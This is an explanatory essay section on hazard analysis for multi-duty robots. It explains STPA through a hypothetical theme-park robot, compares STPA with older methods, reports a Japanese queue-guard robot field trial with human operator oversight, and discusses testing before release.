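Many hazard analysis methods concentrate on parts that can fail. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), for example, engineers list a machine's parts, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who disputed Perrow's conclusion, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find how accidents can happen when every part works as designed.

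The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such a case on the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had installed an antitheft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off in port, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The case also meets the three-condition test, because theft was a known deficiency, the cars would have driven off normally without the device, and a blocked ferry is a different kind of failure from a stolen car.

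An analyst who asked only how the device could break would have missed this. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which can be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about the results. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if the controller and the equipment are working properly. They do this in four steps, illustrated here with the park robot.

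### The park robot, step by step

The analysis begins with *losses*, outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The park might list an injury to a visitor, the loss of the show and the exposure of private pictures from the robot's cameras. The analysts then list *hazards*, states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint by requiring the system to avoid that state.

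| Hazard | Possible loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The footbridge holds more people than it safely can | Injury | The number of people on the bridge must stay within its limit |
| Visitors stay in a dangerous area because they don't know they should leave | Injury | Visitors in danger must receive and understand an instruction to leave |
| The robot moves too close to a visitor | Injury | The robot must keep a minimum distance while moving |
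| People outside the security office can see the camera pictures | Exposure of private pictures | Only the security office may see the pictures |

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts at this stage. "The loudspeaker breaks" is only one possible cause of the second hazard, and an analyst who starts there may overlook the others. The constraints should not name a solution either. If the park wrote "the robot must turn down its music," it might not consider moving the music elsewhere.

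Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback each part sends back. In the park, the managers set the show times. The show program controls the robot's legs and loudspeaker, but the guiding program can take over the legs when the camera counts too many people on the bridge. The security office receives the robot's alerts and can play an evacuation message over loudspeakers on poles around the plaza.

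The diagram shows that the robot can send alerts to the security office but can't receive anything from it. The maker wrote the show program two seasons before the contractor connected the cameras, and neither had the job of telling the robot about an evacuation.

The analysts then go through the commands. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways a command can be hazardous. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long.

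| Type of problem | "Play the show music" | "Guide people off the bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No danger, just a quiet show | The bridge stays overcrowded |
| Given when unsafe | Music starts during an evacuation message | The robot leads people toward a fire |
| Too early or too late | Music resumes before the message ends | The robot arrives after people have started pushing |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A song continues after the message starts | The robot returns to its show while the bridge is still full |

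The music could drown out the message. Suppose the music measures 85 decibels one meter from the robot and drops by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The message measures 75 decibels throughout the plaza, and visitors can understand it only if it is at least 10 decibels louder than the music. The music falls to 65 decibels at ten meters, so anyone closer than that may not understand the instruction to leave, and most of the audience stands within that distance. Turning the music down by 10 decibels would limit the problem to people within about three meters of the robot, which still includes the front row.

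In the last step, the analysts ask why a controller might give each unsafe command. Often its information about the situation is wrong. Thomas (2018) calls this information the *process model* and says it includes the current state of the system and the ways that state can change. Leveson and Thomas's handbook cites the Mars Polar Lander, which needed its engines to slow its descent. Sensors produced a false signal when the landing legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. Thomas (2024) uses the same kind of error to show how software that works correctly can give a command that is unsafe at that moment.

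The robot's show program could play music during an evacuation for several reasons:

- The security office has no way to signal an evacuation to the robot.
- A signal exists, but visitors' phones overload the wireless network that carries it.
- The program receives the signal but treats it as an ordinary announcement.
- The program orders the music to stop, but the loudspeaker finishes the song stored in its memory.

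An obvious fix, a signal that silences the robot during an evacuation, would also silence the directions it gives people, because the guiding program uses the same loudspeaker. The analysts would find this problem by examining the new command, "stop all sound," as they did the others. The park could instead have the signal stop only the music, or have the robot's spoken directions repeat the official message.

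The park could also play the show's music through the loudspeakers on the poles instead of the robot's own. The evacuation message would then replace the music without any signal to the robot. However, the robot might keep dancing without music and hold its audience in place, and a power failure could silence the message everywhere even though the robot's loudspeaker still worked. Moving the music and also signaling the robot to stop dancing seems best, although the park would still have to test the added signal.

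### Does STPA work better than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others did and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method and teach it, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of describing the comparisons.

Other results are more mixed. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman et al. applied the method to a collision-avoidance system for cars. They identified 14 inadequate commands or events and judged the effort moderate. An FMEA analysis of the same system gave similar results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students try STPA and two older methods on three safety-critical systems. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirements, but inexperienced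 analysts needed more time to use it. These results may not apply to professional analysts, and covering more kinds of requirements does not necessarily reduce accidents.

On this evidence, STPA is probably worth using on a machine with several duties, where the danger often comes from conflicts between functions that each work. It may add less for a simple machine whose main risk is a worn part. The worked example also depends on which losses the analysts list at the start. If Waymo's analysts had used STPA on the horn function and listed only collisions and injuries, they could have missed the neighbors' lost sleep. STPA doesn't settle the conflicts it helps find, so somebody at the park still has to decide how readily the robot should interrupt a show. It also doesn't provide an estimate of how often an evacuation will happen.

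### A queue guard in Japan

People with different purposes gave the park robot its jobs one at a time. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot modeled on a human job that already combined several duties. In Japan, security guards often manage queues at public events. They lead newcomers to the end of the line, ask people to stop blocking the way, make announcements and answer questions. The researchers built the robot to do all four.

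The researchers interviewed three guards, then compared a professional guard with four novices in a role-play. The professional stood within a meter of the last person in line, almost as if he were queuing. When a newcomer approached, he made eye contact, stepped aside to offer the spot, and moved to the new end of the line. Most of the novices stood farther away and just pointed. The researchers programmed the professional's behavior into Robovie, a 1.2-meter humanoid robot on wheels, and dressed it in a guard's uniform and hat.

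The robot's duties mostly support one another. It stands at the end of the line, where it can usher newcomers, spot people who haven't lined up and answer questions. It makes announcements only when it has nothing else to do, and leaves 35 seconds between them. It corrects a visitor at most three times, and a human operator has to approve each correction first. Hangzhou's traffic robots similarly refer repeated violations to a police officer, who decides what to do.

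The trial took place at a children's event in 2022, where families lined up for a train ride. The robot worked for about two and a half hours a day over ten days.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Visitors who joined the queue | 2,486 |
| Visitors the robot ushered successfully | 2,421 (97.4%) |
| Valid corrections that visitors obeyed | 52 of 54 |
| Time during which the robot failed to manage the queue | 3.3 of 1,539 minutes |
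| Requests for the operator's help | 265 |

Of the 87 visitors who gave an overall impression, 60 were positive and 6 were negative. When asked whether a robot or a person was better for the job, 23 of 72 visitors preferred the robot, 19 preferred a person, and 30 were neutral. The researchers also interviewed four event workers. Three found the robot useful, and the fourth called it a good attraction but a weak guide.

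The operator contributed more than is apparent from the success rates. He worked for only 44.5 minutes in total but stayed on standby throughout, while another person stood nearby ready to stop the robot. The robot flagged 101 cases of bad behavior, and the operator rejected 39 as false. Without that check, more than a third of the robot's corrections would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. At least once, the operator approved a correction by mistake, and the robot corrected innocent visitors.

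The event was also so noisy, partly because of loud music, that the researchers had the operator interpret visitors' questions instead of using automatic speech recognition. Some visitors thought the robot's voice was too soft, and one worker suspected that people who lined up wrongly had not heard it.

The robot also became an attraction, even though no one had added a show. Children hugged it and held its hand, but some toddlers were afraid of it. Visitors who wanted a long chat kept it from managing the queue, so the researchers limited the length of its conversations, which disappointed some people. They could resolve this conflict between being friendly and doing the main job because they knew which duty came first.

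The trial had no period without the robot, so it can't show how many families would have queued properly anyway. Most visitors were parents, who may have obeyed to set an example. Only six of the visitors the robot corrected gave interviews. Edirisinghe and colleagues add that Japanese guards are unarmed and friendly, so a similar robot might fare worse in a country where guards have a different role. Still, the trial is good evidence that one machine can combine several duties if they serve one purpose and a person is available to make difficult judgments.

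This is weaker evidence for a robot that both entertains and guards, but two other trials are more relevant. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) describes a shop robot that gave friendly directions and also corrected customers. It was designed to seem friendly, make polite requests and never correct anyone by mistake. Many customers and workers liked it during a 13-day trial, though a few customers preferred a person to correct them.

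In a hat shop, another robot made friendly remarks about what customers were doing. The remarks also let customers know that it was paying attention, so one action could serve both duties. Over 11 days, many customers liked the remarks, but it remained unclear whether the remarks prevented bad behavior. Success at the friendly duty may be easier to prove than success at the protective one, because a shop can ask customers whether they enjoyed a remark but can't easily count the thefts the robot prevented.

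### Checks before release

Suppose the park robot now has six functions: it dances, guides people, stops for obstacles, sends alerts, answers questions and silences its music during an evacuation. The maker can test all 15 pairs by triggering both functions at once. Functions can conflict even if they don't use the same part of the robot, such as the legs. The music and the evacuation message came from different loudspeakers, but the sounds mixed in the air, and the antitheft device shared no part with the ferry. If the maker tests only functions that share something, it should therefore also count space, sound, radio signals and visitors' attention as shared.

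Testing functions in pairs won't reveal every failure. In an evacuation, the robot might silence its music, set off to guide people and then freeze in an exit because the crowd triggers its obstacle stop. Six functions form only 20 groups of three, so the park could rehearse them all in a few days. Thirty functions would form far too many groups to rehearse, so the analysts would have to use a method like STPA to choose the most important ones.

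If the park plans to run four robots, it should test four together, including in the places where they wait and recharge. Waymo's cars began honking at one another in such a place. On the ferries, a group of disabled rental cars stopped the service, when one would have been just a nuisance.

The park should also test whether its human backup can keep up when many robots need help at once. The Japanese operator was busy for about 3 percent of the robot's working time, so based on average workload, one operator could serve 34 such robots. But he spent an average of 18 seconds on each suspected case of bad behavior. If all 34 robots flagged somebody at once, the last would wait about ten minutes, and the visitor would probably have left by then.

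A machine's behavior while it waits for an operator matters as much as the length of the queue. If no answer comes, a guard robot can leave a visitor uncorrected, which is usually harmless, but a robotaxi may block a fire engine. The park can test its robot by disconnecting the operator during a rehearsal and watching where the robot stops.

The park should also find out whether it can withdraw a fix before adding it. OpenAI, for example, could quickly restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. Withdrawal is harder once other parts or people depend on the fix, as the second correction to the park's crowd counter depended on the first. If the managers send the evening stewards home because the robot now guides people during evacuations, switching off that function will leave the plaza less safe than it was before the robot arrived. The stewards should stay until the robot has worked through several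 drills, and at least one drill should be held with the new function off.
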